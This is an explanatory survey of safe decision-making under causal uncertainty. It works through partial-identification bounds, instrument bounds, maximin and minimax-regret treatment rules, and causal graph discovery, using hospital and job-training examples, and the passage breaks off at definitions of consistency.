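# Safe decisions when causes are uncertain: unknown causal graphs, unknown mechanisms and formal guarantees

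## Causal structure, causal mechanisms and the parts of a safety guarantee

Causal inference is the part of statistics and computer science that studies the effects of actions, such as what would happen to patients if a hospital changed a treatment, or to employment if a government expanded a training programme. Its standard methods assume some knowledge of which variables cause which. Decision-makers often lack some or all of that knowledge and cannot wait to get it. Safe decision-making under causal uncertainty is the study of how to act in that position and what one can prove in advance about the results.

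Avery's doctoral thesis proposal at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Safe Decision-Making under Causal Uncertainty*, attributes causal uncertainty to unknown causal structures (which variables cause which) and unknown causal mechanisms (how they do so). It defines safe decision-making as the ability to make decisions and learn policies that keep "formal guarantees on system behavior under reasonable assumptions". A policy is a rule that gives each case an action, or a probability for each action. The definition of safety doesn't specify which behaviour the guarantees cover, how firm they must be, or to whom the assumptions must seem reasonable. Researchers have settled these points differently, so the word "safe" is not very informative on its own.

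### Structural causal models

Nearly all the results rest on one mathematical object, the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1990s. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the usual formal definition. A model consists of

- a set of variables V₁, …, Vₙ, whose values the model explains, such as treatment and recovery;
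- a set of hidden inputs U, which factors outside the model determine;
- one function for each variable, vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), which computes its value from the values paᵢ of its direct causes (its "parents") and from its own share uᵢ of the hidden inputs;
- a probability distribution P(U) over the hidden inputs.

The functions are deterministic and all randomness comes from U, so one value of U can represent one patient, including everything about her that the records leave out. Given that value, the functions determine every variable in the model. A variable's causal mechanism consists of its function and the distribution of its hidden input. Together they describe how the variable's value depends on its direct causes and on chance.

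The causal graph follows from the functions. It has an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes, and it has no cycles if the model has no feedback loops. Huang, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Bayesian Optimization*, a survey of methods that use causal knowledge to choose experiments, point out that the graph shows which variables are direct causes of others but not the form or size of any effect. The functions determine the form and size, and countless sets of functions share the same graph.

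An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. It replaces the function for X with the constant x, which removes every arrow into X, and leaves all the other functions unchanged. A new policy works the same way, but replaces the old way of deciding X with a rule instead of a constant. In both cases, we assume that the other functions stay the same, which may not be true. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, notes that social interactions may give a full-scale programme different results from those of a small experiment. For example, if everyone took a training course, employers could well interpret its certificate differently, and a model that omitted this response would make the wrong prediction.

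### Observing a value and setting it

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use job training as their standard case. People with more education or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol. In an invented example, half the population is motivated and the course has no effect. Motivated people enrol with probability 0.8 and find work with probability 0.7, while the others enrol with probability 0.2 and find work with probability 0.3. Among those who took the course, 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% have work, against 38% of those who did not. If everyone took the course, employment would stay at 50%. If X = 1 means taking the course and Y = 1 means having work, then E[Y | X = 1] = 0.62 is the average outcome among people who happened to take the course, while E[Y | do(X = 1)] = 0.50 is the average outcome if everyone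 were made to take it.

If the records include motivation, an analyst can still get the right answer, by comparing like with like and then averaging over the whole population:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

When Z is motivation, the sum is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50, whether or not people take the course. Statisticians call this back-door adjustment. Roughly, it is valid when Z accounts for all the causes that X and Y share and contains no effects of X.

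If the records omit motivation, it becomes a hidden confounder, which is an unrecorded common cause of the action and the outcome. In the formal model, it is a hidden input to the functions for both X and Y. *Towards Safe Policy Learning under Partial Identifiability*, by Joshi, Zhang and Bareinboim, gives a medical example. A physician may unintentionally prescribe a new drug more often to patients with better access to healthcare, which makes the drug look more effective in the health records than it is.

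### What more data cannot settle

A larger sample would not solve this problem. A second model, in which motivation plays no part and the course itself raises employment from 38% to 62%, would produce exactly the same records of training and employment as the first. An effect is identifiable if unlimited data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, so the effect here is not identifiable. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that passive observations underdetermine the effects of interventions in almost all models (all but a set of measure zero). The analyst therefore has to add assumptions, usually in the form of a causal graph that is at least partly known. If the assumptions are too weak to identify the effect, the analyst can only give bounds on it.

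*Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty due to a finite sample from uncertainty due to hidden confounders. More records of the same kind reduce the first, but reducing the second requires measuring new variables or running a randomised trial. The paper's method uses an existing dataset to estimate when more records would probably not help to pick the best action.

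Huang and colleagues distinguish non-identifiability from a worse failure, a wrong causal graph. When the graph is correct but the effect is unidentifiable, an analyst using a sound procedure can detect the problem and start from an uninformative prior. A wrong graph can instead lead the procedure to produce an overconfident, biased estimate. In stress tests with altered graphs and omitted variables, the ranking of the methods they compared changed substantially.

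Some questions go beyond interventions to counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Wang and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a player stands to win $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, calls heads, and loses. Calling heads instead of tails has no effect on average, but for this flip, calling tails would have won the $10,000. Even a perfect randomised trial does not generally settle such questions, because it shows the outcome of only one treatment for each person. Counterfactuals are needed to claim that a policy leaves no individual worse off, though not to make claims about averages.

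### Unknown mechanisms and unknown structure

Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, use smoking and lung cancer as an example of a known causal structure with an unknown mechanism. Smoking causes lung cancer, but the exact probability of cancer at each level of smoking is uncertain, and the best available knowledge may be a range of possible curves. In their longer example, a hospital analyst wants a rule for prescribing medication against LDL cholesterol. She knows that high LDL raises the risk of cardiovascular events. But because those events have many other causes, she doesn't know how much of the risk to attribute to LDL, and the answer can change who should get the drug.

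*Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (Kaptein, 2025) analyses a case in which the direction of the causal arrow is uncertain. An agency finds a strong correlation between training (X) and later employment (Y). The course may give people skills, or good job prospects may lead people to train, for instance because employers encourage training among workers they already think promising. If the arrow runs from training to employment, expanding the programme puts more people in work. If it runs the other way, E[Y | do(X = x)] = E[Y] for every x, and the money is wasted.

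Kaptein objects that analysts commonly pick the more likely causal direction, say at 60% confidence, and then proceed as though it were certain. Kaptein would instead weight the two directions by their probabilities. This is sensible if the probabilities are sound, but it protects the expected result rather than the worst one. The two-variable set-up also omits the hidden confounder from the earlier example, which would produce the same correlation even if neither variable caused the other.

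The two kinds of uncertainty overlap somewhat. In the equations that Avery and colleagues use, each arrow has a coefficient, and a coefficient of zero means there is no arrow. A range of coefficients that includes zero therefore covers some uncertainty about the graph. This helps less with a dispute like Kaptein's, because Avery and colleagues can add arrows this way only where no cycle results.

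Papers also differ in what they mean by "causal uncertainty". In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) study sequential decisions, where each action moves a system from one state to another with some probability. They use "causal uncertainty" only for the fact that many structural causal models reproduce the same transition probabilities but differ on what would have happened under another action. They call errors in estimating those probabilities from finite data "statistical uncertainty". In Avery's vocabulary, their causal uncertainty would be the special case of an unknown mechanism under a known graph.

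### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee about a policy has four parts: the quantity it bounds, the models it covers, the probability with which it holds, and the assumptions behind it. A typical one has this shape:

Under assumptions A, for every model M in the set 𝓜: P( Q(π, M) ≥ q ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here π is the policy learned from data, Q is the quantity of interest, q is the promised level and δ is the chance of failure that the user accepts. The set 𝓜 is called an uncertainty set when someone takes a worst case over it.

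One result of Rahman and colleagues fits the form well. Their quantity is the average outcome under one action minus the average outcome under the best of the others. The models are all structural causal models that have the given graph and generate a distribution of observations inside a confidence set, a region around the frequencies in the data. The probability is 1 − α, the chance that this region contains the true distribution. As for assumptions, the variables must be discrete, and the analyst must know the graph, including which pairs of variables share a hidden confounder. If the lowest difference over all these models is zero or more, then with probability at least 1 − α no other action is better on average. (In practice they search for the lowest value with neural networks, which find it only approximately, so the proof covers the exact bound and not quite the program.)

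The probability 1 − α refers to the random sampling of the data, not to the chance that a given patient recovers. If the data were sampled many times, the confidence set would miss the truth in at most a fraction α of the samples. Some proofs assume that the distribution of the data is known exactly. Their guarantees don't need the 1 − α qualification, but they require unlimited data, which is never available in practice.

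Most of the argument is about the assumptions. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions become stronger. Weaker assumptions, however, can make an inference less informative. Lally and colleagues make two assumptions about how far a counterfactual outcome may depart from the observed one, and report that without them the range for a probability tends to be loose and can even run from 0 to 1, which excludes nothing. Avery and colleagues list five assumptions for their method and say the strongest is that the direct causes of every uncertain variable are known. They defend it for medicine, where trials and earlier research supply much of that knowledge. Whether it is reasonable elsewhere depends on the field and cannot be settled by a proof.

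### What "safe" has meant

The meaning of "safe" depends on the quantity in the first part of the guarantee. Avery and colleagues use the worst-case value, which is a policy's lowest expected outcome over the uncertainty set 𝓤, and look for the policy that maximizes it: max_π min_{P∈𝓤} E[Y(π)]. Joshi and colleagues want a policy that does at least as well as the baseline policy, the one now in use. When a learner experiments under a safety limit, the quantity may be the violation rate, the share of decisions that break the limit. Other work concerns counterfactual harm, where a person has a worse outcome than they would have had under another action. Still other work bounds the probability that an action leads to a harmful event.

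A policy can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a new policy raises recoveries from 40 to 45 in every hundred patients. It beats its baseline, but it may do so by helping fifteen patients recover while ten others who would have recovered under the baseline do not. Similarly, the policy with the best worst case may still have a worst case that is worse than present practice.

Comparison with a baseline is easier than the other tests in one respect, because only the new policy's value is uncertain. Joshi and colleagues observe that the current policy's value is the average outcome in the records, even when there are hidden confounders.

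Avery also divides the problem by where the information comes from. In the offline setting, the learner has only previously collected data. In the online setting, it can make targeted interventions to learn more about its environment, so the interventions themselves have to be safe. The proposal considers two restrictions for the online setting. One keeps exploration within a set of safe states, and the other requires each intervention to be safe relative to a baseline policy.

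### A treatment decision

Most of these difficulties arise even in an offline problem with two variables. Half of a hospital's patients get a treatment. The recovery rate is 70% among treated patients and 50% among untreated patients, so under present practice 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 60% of all patients recover. The hospital has enough records that sampling error hardly matters.

The doctors chose whom to treat, and they may have used information that nobody recorded, such as how frail a patient looked or whether there was family at home to help. The 70% overstates the recovery rate we would see if everyone were treated if the doctors favoured patients who would have done well anyway, and understates it if they kept the treatment for the worst cases. The 70% is E[Y | X = 1], the recovery rate among patients the doctors chose to treat. To decide whether to treat everyone, the hospital needs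 E[Y | do(X = 1)], the recovery rate if every patient got the treatment, and has to compare it with the 60% it already achieves.

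## Bounding effects that data cannot identify, and choosing by the bounds (from 1990)

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of its patients would recover if it treated all of them. Its doctors treated half of them, and 70% of that half recovered. The hospital doesn't know what share of the untreated half would have recovered with treatment. In 1990 the economist Charles Manski proposed reporting the full range of answers that this unknown rate allows, instead of assuming a value for it.

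### Bounds from the records alone

The derivation, which Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, repeats for philosophers of science, splits the population by the treatment people received. Write Y(1) for the outcome a patient would have with the treatment, whether or not she got it. Its average over everyone is the quantity the hospital wants, E[Y | do(X = 1)], and

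E[Y(1)] = E[Y(1) | X = 1] · P(X = 1) + E[Y(1) | X = 0] · P(X = 0)

The records give three of the four numbers on the right. Half the patients got the treatment, half did not, and the treated half recovered at a rate of 0.7. The fourth number is the rate at which the untreated patients would have recovered with the treatment. No record contains it, but since it is a rate, it lies between 0 and 1. Putting in the two extremes gives

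0.7 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.35 ≤ E[Y | do(X = 1)] ≤ 0.7 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.85

If nobody is treated, the same steps give a range from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. The two missing rates belong to different patients, so neither restricts the other. The effect of the treatment can therefore be as low as 0.35 − 0.75 = −0.40 or as high as 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60.

Counting patients gives the same range. Forty per cent either recovered without the treatment (25%) or took it and did not recover (15%), and in the worst case the treatment harms all of them. The other 60% either took it and recovered or went without it and did not recover, and in the best case it helps all of them. For any yes-or-no outcome the two shares add up to one, so the range for the effect always has a width of exactly 1 and includes zero, which means no one can tell from such records alone whether a treatment does more good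 than harm.

The guarantee is very firm but not very informative. It bounds the average outcome under an action across all models that reproduce the records, with hidden confounding of any strength. The bounds hold with certainty because the derivation treats the recorded frequencies as exact. Beyond that, it assumes only that the outcome has a known minimum and maximum and that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's recovery. Without a known minimum and maximum, as with income, the range is infinite.

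Collecting more records would not narrow the range for treating everyone. The range is 0.5 wide because half the patients went untreated, and about half of any new records would also lack an outcome under treatment. A larger sample would only give more precise estimates of the 0.7 recovery rate and the share of patients treated. To get a single number, the analyst has to assume something about the missing outcomes, most often that they are "missing at random", so that untreated patients would have recovered with the treatment as often as treated ones did. The effect would then be 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The design of a randomised trial justifies this assumption if everyone complies. Manski argues that it is rarely credible for records of ordinary practice, where somebody chose which patients to treat.

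Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey had suggested a similar worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, but Cochran later wrote that the values it gave were too large to be useful. Manski regards the wide range as a starting point. It shows how much of any sharper conclusion comes from assumptions, which the analyst can then add one at a time to see what each contributes.

### Narrowing the range with an instrument

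The best-known addition is an instrument, a variable that influences the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. Manski and the epidemiologist James Robins independently worked out bounds with instruments around 1990. In Manski's example, three clinicians treat patients in different ways, and each clinician's records alone give a range for the survival probability under some treatment: [0.4, 0.7], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.5, 1]. If all three see the same mix of patients, the true probability must lie where the ranges overlap, which is [0.5, 0.6], and both ends of the overlap come from the two wider ranges. If the sickest patients go to the most experienced clinician, the assumption fails and the answer may be wrong.

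Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, a paper first published in 1994, got tighter bounds from an instrument by writing the problem as a linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. In their trial, a lottery assigns the treatment (Z), but people decide for themselves whether to take it (X). Whatever the hidden factors are, with yes-or-no variables a person can respond to the assignment in only four ways: never take the treatment, take it only if assigned, take it only if not assigned, or always take it. The person's outcome can also depend on the treatment in only four ways: never recover, recover only with it, recover only without it, or always recover. Together these give sixteen types of people, so a model of the trial consists of the share q of each type, where the shares are nonnegative and add up to one.

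The average effect is the share of people who recover only with the treatment minus the share who recover only without it. Each observed frequency is a sum of four of the q's. For example, the people in the assigned group who took the treatment and recovered are those who take it either only if assigned or always, and who recover either only with it or always. There are eight such equations, four for each group, and the program finds the lowest and highest average effect among all sets of shares that satisfy them. By tracking the steps of a standard algorithm for solving such programs, Balke and Pearl obtained general formulas for the range. Its lower end is the largest of eight short expressions in the observed frequencies, and its upper end is the smallest of eight others.

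They illustrate the method with invented data about an antacid, PeptAid, whose marketer posts free samples to a random tenth of the households in a city. The outcome is a peptic ulcer in the following month, so a negative effect means that PeptAid prevents ulcers. Half the people who took PeptAid developed ulcers, against 26% of those who did not. The records alone put the effect between −0.41 and 0.59. Intersecting the ranges for households with and without a sample, as in the example of the clinicians, narrows this to between −0.36 and 0.01. The linear program narrows it further, to between −0.23 and −0.15, so PeptAid prevents ulcers on average even though the people who took it had more of them. The program gives a narrower range because a single set of sixteen shares has to account for both groups at once, while the intersection handles each treatment separately. In this example the free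 sample put people off PeptAid. Only 31% of those who received a sample took it, against 64% of the others, and those who received a sample had far more ulcers.

The same equations also bound what would have happened to particular people. Someone who received the sample, took it and developed an ulcer would have had at most a 7% chance of developing one without PeptAid. A product can therefore benefit the population and still cause nearly all the ulcers in one group of its users.

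The bounds that Balke and Pearl call "assumption-free" make no assumptions about how people comply or respond, but they do require that the lottery be fair and that the assignment affect the outcome only through the treatment. If a leaflet about diet came with the free sample, the bounds could exclude the true effect. *A path-sampling method to partially identify causal effects in instrumental variable models* (2019) generalises the linear program from yes-or-no variables to continuous treatments, outcomes and instruments.

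Economists more often use an instrument to get a single number, the average effect among "compliers", the people whose treatment the instrument changes. A standard formula gives this average under some further assumptions. Balke and Pearl note that nobody can tell from the data who the compliers are, and Manski says that their average effect isn't relevant to policy. Manski's claim seems too strong, because this average would help someone deciding whether to extend the lottery. But a hospital considering treating everyone needs the average effect over everyone, and it has only bounds on that.

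### Three rules for choosing

Suppose the hospital has no instrument and has to decide with its original ranges. It can treat a randomly chosen share δ of patients, from nobody (δ = 0) to everyone (δ = 1). Let a be the recovery rate if nobody is treated, which is between 0.25 and 0.75, and b the rate if everyone is treated, which is between 0.35 and 0.85. The hospital's recovery rate will be (1 − δ)a + δb. Either a or b may be larger, so the hospital cannot tell which δ is best.

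One option is to maximise the expected recovery rate, which requires a prior (a probability distribution over the unknown rates). If the hospital considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely for both missing rates, b averages 0.60 and a averages 0.50, so it treats everyone. If it trusts its doctors more and expects only 20% of the patients they left untreated to recover with the treatment, b averages 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45, so it treats nobody. More records of the same kind would not correct a bad prior, because they contain none of the missing outcomes. Kaptein's weighting of two causal directions is also an expected-value rule and depends on its weights in the same way.

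A hospital without a credible prior can use maximin, choosing the policy with the highest worst-case value. At worst a is 0.25 and b is 0.35, so the hospital treats everyone and is guaranteed a recovery rate of at least 0.35. The true rate is 0.35 only if none of the patients whom the doctors left untreated would recover with the treatment.

Minimax regret compares each policy with the best one available in each possible state of the world, and picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the treatment is as good as it can be (a = 0.25, b = 0.85), treating everyone is best, and treating only a share δ falls short by 0.60(1 − δ). If it is as bad as it can be (a = 0.75, b = 0.35), treating nobody is best, and the shortfall is 0.40δ. The first shortfall falls as δ rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

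0.60(1 − δ) = 0.40δ, so δ = 0.60, with a maximum regret of 0.24

The hospital would treat 60% of its patients, chosen at random. If it had to treat all patients alike, it would treat everyone, which has a maximum regret of 0.40, compared with 0.60 for treating nobody.

The 60% depends on measuring success by the recovery rate. Manski also gives the formula for a planner who measures welfare by the logarithm of that rate, and so cares more about a loss when recovery is already low. With the hospital's numbers, this planner treats 57%. Using the logarithm doesn't change the maximin choice, because maximin uses only the ranking of outcomes.

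### Keeping the doctors in place

The hospital's present recovery rate is 0.60. Under maximin, it would treat everyone, which guarantees a recovery rate of only 0.35, so a maximin choice need not be safe relative to the baseline.

At present, 35% of all patients get the treatment and recover, and 25% recover without it. In the worst case, only the first group would recover if everyone were treated, and only the second if nobody were. The present recovery rate is the sum of these two worst-case rates, so whatever the exact percentages, neither policy can guarantee as high a rate unless one of the groups is empty. Rules based on recorded traits such as age have the same problem, because in the worst case they fail every patient who recovered under the action the rule would not have chosen. With bounds from the records alone, nobody can prove that a new rule is at least as good as present practice.

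The hospital could add present practice to its list of options, but this would mean leaving the doctors in place and letting them keep deciding whom to treat. The doctors treat half the patients, and the 60% recovery rate depends on which half they chose. They may have used information that nobody recorded, which therefore can't be copied into a rule. A rule that treats half the patients at random has a recovery rate equal to the average of a and b, which may be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.80. If the doctors keep deciding, the 0.60 will continue to hold as long as future patients and doctors resemble past ones.

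The options compare as follows. The last two columns give the maximum regret before and after the hospital lists present practice among its options.

| Policy | Range of recovery rates | Maximum regret, doctors not listed | Maximum regret, doctors listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Treat everyone | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Treat 60% by lot | 0.31 to 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
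| Treat 70% by lot | 0.32 to 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Leave all patients to the doctors | 0.60 | – | 0.25 |
| Treat 20% picked by lot, leave 80% to the doctors | 0.55 to 0.65 | – | 0.20 |

When leaving the decision to the doctors is an option, a hospital that follows maximin changes nothing. One that follows minimax regret leaves 80% of patients to the doctors and treats the other 20%, chosen at random. This could still lower recovery to 0.55, so minimax regret does not guarantee the baseline either, though it comes much closer than before.

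### Manski's case for decision theory

Philosophers of science call it underdetermination when the same evidence fits several theories. Scientists commonly respond by accepting one, often the simplest. Manski knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more often true, and he adds that people who discuss the preference for simplicity don't consider whether it leads to good decisions. He proposes instead that the planner keep every possibility that the data and credible assumptions allow, and choose an action by a rule that takes all of them into account. The bounds give this set of possibilities, which decision theorists call the state space.

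In medical trials, a new treatment conventionally replaces the old one only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that they are equally good. The test usually allows a 5% chance of rejecting that hypothesis when it is true and a 10–20% chance of missing a real difference, however much either mistake would harm patients. A decision based on regret instead weighs both mistakes in the same way, by multiplying the probability of each by the welfare that patients would lose.

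Manski likes the resulting division of labour, in which society decides what counts as welfare and researchers determine which states are possible. He accepts that a planner can then call a choice reasonable but never optimal. He also concedes that decision theory offers no protection against possibilities nobody has thought to list. This second limit is more serious for safety, because the worst case on an incomplete list may not be the true worst case.

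In his 2025 paper, Manski applies the approach to drug doses. Trials often test only one or two doses, and for cancer drugs the tested dose is often the highest that patients can tolerate. If a larger dose always works at least as well against the disease and causes at least as many side effects, the results at the tested doses bound the results at untested ones. In his computations with three or four dose levels, a clinician who minimises maximum regret sometimes picks a dose that no trial has tested.

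The usual complaint about maximin is that it is too pessimistic. It judges a policy only by its lowest possible result, so a hospital would reject a treatment with a range of 0.59 to 0.95 in favour of an option known to yield 0.60. The patient example has the same flaw. Its worst case for treating everyone assumes that none of the untreated patients would have recovered with treatment, although half of them recovered without it, and few doctors would believe that. The pessimism comes partly from the bounds, and a credible limit on the strength of the hidden confounding would exclude such extremes before any rule is applied.

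Minimax regret has a different weakness. Its ranking of two policies can depend on what else is on the list, because it measures regret against the best option listed. In the table, when the hospital considers only lotteries, treating 60% has a lower maximum regret than treating 70% (0.24 against 0.28). Once the hospital lists the doctors as well, treating 70% becomes slightly better (0.28 against 0.29), although neither lottery has changed. Manski prefers the rule to maximin because a policy with a small maximum regret is close to the best available in every possible state. But the best available depends on which options are listed, so a planner who cares about the baseline should include it.

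Many people also object to treating similar patients differently by lottery. Manski answers that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, although he admits that patients end up with different treatments. The lottery is also a randomised experiment. If the hospital treats a random 20% of its patients, their recovery rate estimates b without confounding, and next year's decision no longer has to rely on a range from 0.35 to 0.85.

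### Telling when more records would not help

The methods above treat the recorded frequencies as exact. With a finite sample, some of the width of a wide range may be due to chance. To tell how much additional records could narrow the range, Rahman and colleagues compute it many times, once for each distribution that could plausibly have produced the data.

Suppose the hospital has 2,000 records. The treatment's effect can be anything from −s to 1 − s, where s is the share of patients who recovered without the treatment or failed to recover with it. The estimate of s is 0.40, and a standard inequality gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.43. If s is 0.37, the effect lies between −0.37 and 0.63, and if s is 0.43, between −0.43 and 0.57. Effects from −0.37 to 0.57 are possible for every s in that interval, and Rahman and colleagues call this range the inner region. Effects from −0.43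 to −0.37 and from 0.57 to 0.63 are possible for only some s in the interval, and these form the outer band. More records may remove the outer band but are unlikely to remove the inner region.

The test looks at where zero falls and leads to one of three recommendations:

- If the inner region and outer band both lie above zero, choose the action.
- If the inner region has zero inside it, measure another variable, such as an instrument, or run a trial.
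- In all other cases, collect more records.

The second recommendation rests on a theorem. If the inner region extends to both sides of zero, then with probability at least 1 − α, even unlimited records of the same variables would not settle the decision. This is because, with that probability, the true distribution is one of the plausible ones. The inner region contains only effects that every plausible distribution allows, so the true distribution also allows both positive and negative effects. The theorem covers all models with the given graph and, like the rest of the method, assumes discrete variables and a correct graph. It does not guarantee how well any policy will work.

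The hospital can answer without the test, because the range from the records alone always includes zero. The test is more useful when there is an instrument. In a simulation with a hidden confounder and 1,000 records, three existing methods put the effect between about −0.35 and 0.64 but did not show how to narrow the range. The inner region ran from −0.26 to 0.56, which included zero, so the recommendation was to measure something else. Adding an instrument shrank the inner region to between 0.02 and 0.44, but the outer band still reached below zero. With a second instrument and 10,000 records, the whole range was above zero at 90% confidence, and the method chose the treatment.

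Rahman and colleagues also used 92,000 real family records to ask whether having more than two children changes how many mothers work. They compared the share of mothers who work with the share who would work if all of them had more than two children. The inner region for the second share ran from 0.20 to 0.87 with 1,000 records and from 0.14 to 0.87 with all 92,000. The total width of the outer band shrank from 0.16 to 0.04, but the actual share stayed inside the inner region, so the extra records did not help settle the question. The instrument was whether the first two children were of the same sex, since parents of two boys or two girls more often have a third child. With only 2,000 records, it gave a narrower inner region for the effect (−0.33 to 0.22) than all 92,000 records did without it (−0.57 to 0.36).

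Zero lies well inside these bounds of −0.33 to 0.22, so by the paper's own test they do not determine the sign of the effect. The paper nevertheless interprets them as suggesting a negative effect, in line with an earlier estimate of −0.12 by the economists Angrist and Evans.

A small sample can also leave the inner region empty when the true range is wide, in which case the method keeps asking for records that will not help. A further theorem gives a total sample size beyond which the region is not empty, with probability at least 1 − 2α:

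N = 8Λ² ln(2m/α) / w²

Here w is the width of the true range, Λ limits how fast its ends move as the frequencies change, and m is the number of combinations of values the variables can take. Halving w quadruples the number of records needed. Because w is unknown in practice, the formula gives only a rough idea of the order of magnitude and can't be used to plan a study.

The program that runs the test is less reliable than the theorem. It tries only about 100 of the plausible distributions, and untried ones could have ruled out more values, so the inner region it finds may be too large. The program may then stop collecting records too early. If its neural networks fall short of the true ends of a range, the computed range is too narrow, and the program may choose an action too early. The search can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and with 18 yes-or-no variables it took six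 to seven hours on two graphics processors. A wrong graph would be worse than any of these problems, because a missing arrow can make the method treat an unidentifiable effect as identifiable.

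## When the causal graph itself is unknown (from the 1990s)

Each of the bounds above starts from a causal graph that somebody has drawn. Around 1990, computer scientists, philosophers and statisticians began developing methods for learning the graph from data, mainly by checking which variables are independent of each other. These methods often find several graphs that fit the data equally well, so a decision-maker still has to act without knowing which one is right.

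### What independences reveal

Suppose a survey records each worker's hours of training (X), score on a skills test (S) and wage (Y), all in the same week, so the dates don't show which came first. Even with no hidden confounders, the three variables can form 25 different graphs without cycles.

Two variables are independent given a third if, among people with the same value of the third, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Say the correlation is 0.6 between training and test scores, 0.5 between test scores and wages, and 0.3 between training and wages. If the variables are jointly normal, training and wages are independent given the score exactly when their correlation is the product of the other two, as it is here (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). So among workers with the same score, those with more training don't earn more on average.

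The table compares four of the 25 graphs. The last column gives the effect on wages of one more standard deviation of training, in standard deviations of wages.

| Graph | Training and wages overall | Training and wages given the score | Effect of training on wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → S → Y | dependent | independent | 0.3 |
| X ← S → Y | dependent | independent | 0 |
| X ← S ← Y | dependent | independent | 0 |
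| X → S ← Y | independent | dependent | 0 |

The last graph doesn't fit the survey. Its two arrows meet at S, which makes S a "collider". If training and higher wages both raised test scores and had no other connection, they would be independent overall but dependent among workers with the same score, because someone who scored well with little training would probably have a high wage.

The other three graphs fit equally well. In the first, training improves skills and skills raise wages. In the second, skilled people are more likely to enrol and also earn more. In the third, better-paid jobs build skills, and skilled people are more likely to enrol. Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are called Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl showed in 1990 that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same colliders,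 counting only colliders whose two causes are not directly connected. Ni's 2026 review, *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, uses the same three graphs as a running example. If the noise is normally distributed, even unlimited records cannot show which of the three is right, or whether training affects wages at all.

A fourth variable can determine the directions of the arrows. Suppose the survey also records years of schooling (W), and that schooling and training are independent overall but dependent given the test score. Then the score must be a collider, with arrows from both training and schooling. The arrow between the score and wages must point to wages. If it pointed to the score, the score would be a collider between training and wages, and those two would be independent overall, which they are not. With every arrow directed, the effect of training is 0.3.

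The PC algorithm, a standard search method from this period, follows the same steps. It removes the connection between any two variables that it finds independent given some set of the others, then looks for colliders, and finally works out which other directions follow. Any connection that could point either way stays undirected. Each step depends on the tests before it, so one mistaken test can cause further errors. Padh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong And Here's How To Deal With It*, say that such compounding errors often make these methods unreliable in practice.

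### Faithfulness and cancelling effects

The search relies on two assumptions about how the graph relates to the data. Under the Markov assumption, every independence that the graph implies holds in the data. Under the faithfulness assumption, the data contain no other independences. Without faithfulness, an analyst could not remove a connection because two variables were independent, since two effects might have cancelled each other out.

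For example, suppose training raises test scores by 0.6 and scores raise wages by 0.5, but hours spent in training also lower wages directly by 0.3, because trainees miss out on work experience. (All the numbers are in standard deviations.) The total effect of training on wages is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0, so training and wages are uncorrelated overall, though dependent given the score. The last graph in the table has the same pattern, so an analyst who assumes faithfulness would conclude that wages affect test scores and that scores don't affect wages. She would predict that a tutoring scheme that raises scores would leave wages unchanged, when in fact wages would rise by 0.5 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in scores.

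The analyst can make the same mistake when the effects nearly cancel, even though faithfulness then holds. Defenders of faithfulness point out that exact cancellation is a coincidence, and in the example it requires a direct effect of exactly −0.3. If the direct effect is −0.299, the correlation between training and wages is 0.001. With 10,000 records, the standard error is about 0.01, so a test at the usual 5% level finds no correlation about 95% of the time. The analyst would need about eight million records for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation, and a hundred times as many if the direct effect were −0.2999.

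### Why faithfulness gives no finite-sample guarantee

By 2003 there were two conflicting views about learning causes from observational data. Search methods from the 1990s provably found the right answer as the sample grew, under weak conditions and even with possible hidden confounders. Statisticians, however, commonly held that no consistent estimate of a causal effect exists in that situation. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) set out to resolve the conflict in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*. The answer depends on what "consistent" means. Let τ(M) be the true effect in model M and τ̂ₙ an estimate from n records. For any margin of error ε > 0,

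- pointwise consistency: for each model M in 𝓜, P( |τ̂ₙ − τ(M)| > ε ) → 0 as n grows;
- uniform consistency: the largest value of this probability over all M in 𝓜 → 0 as n grows.

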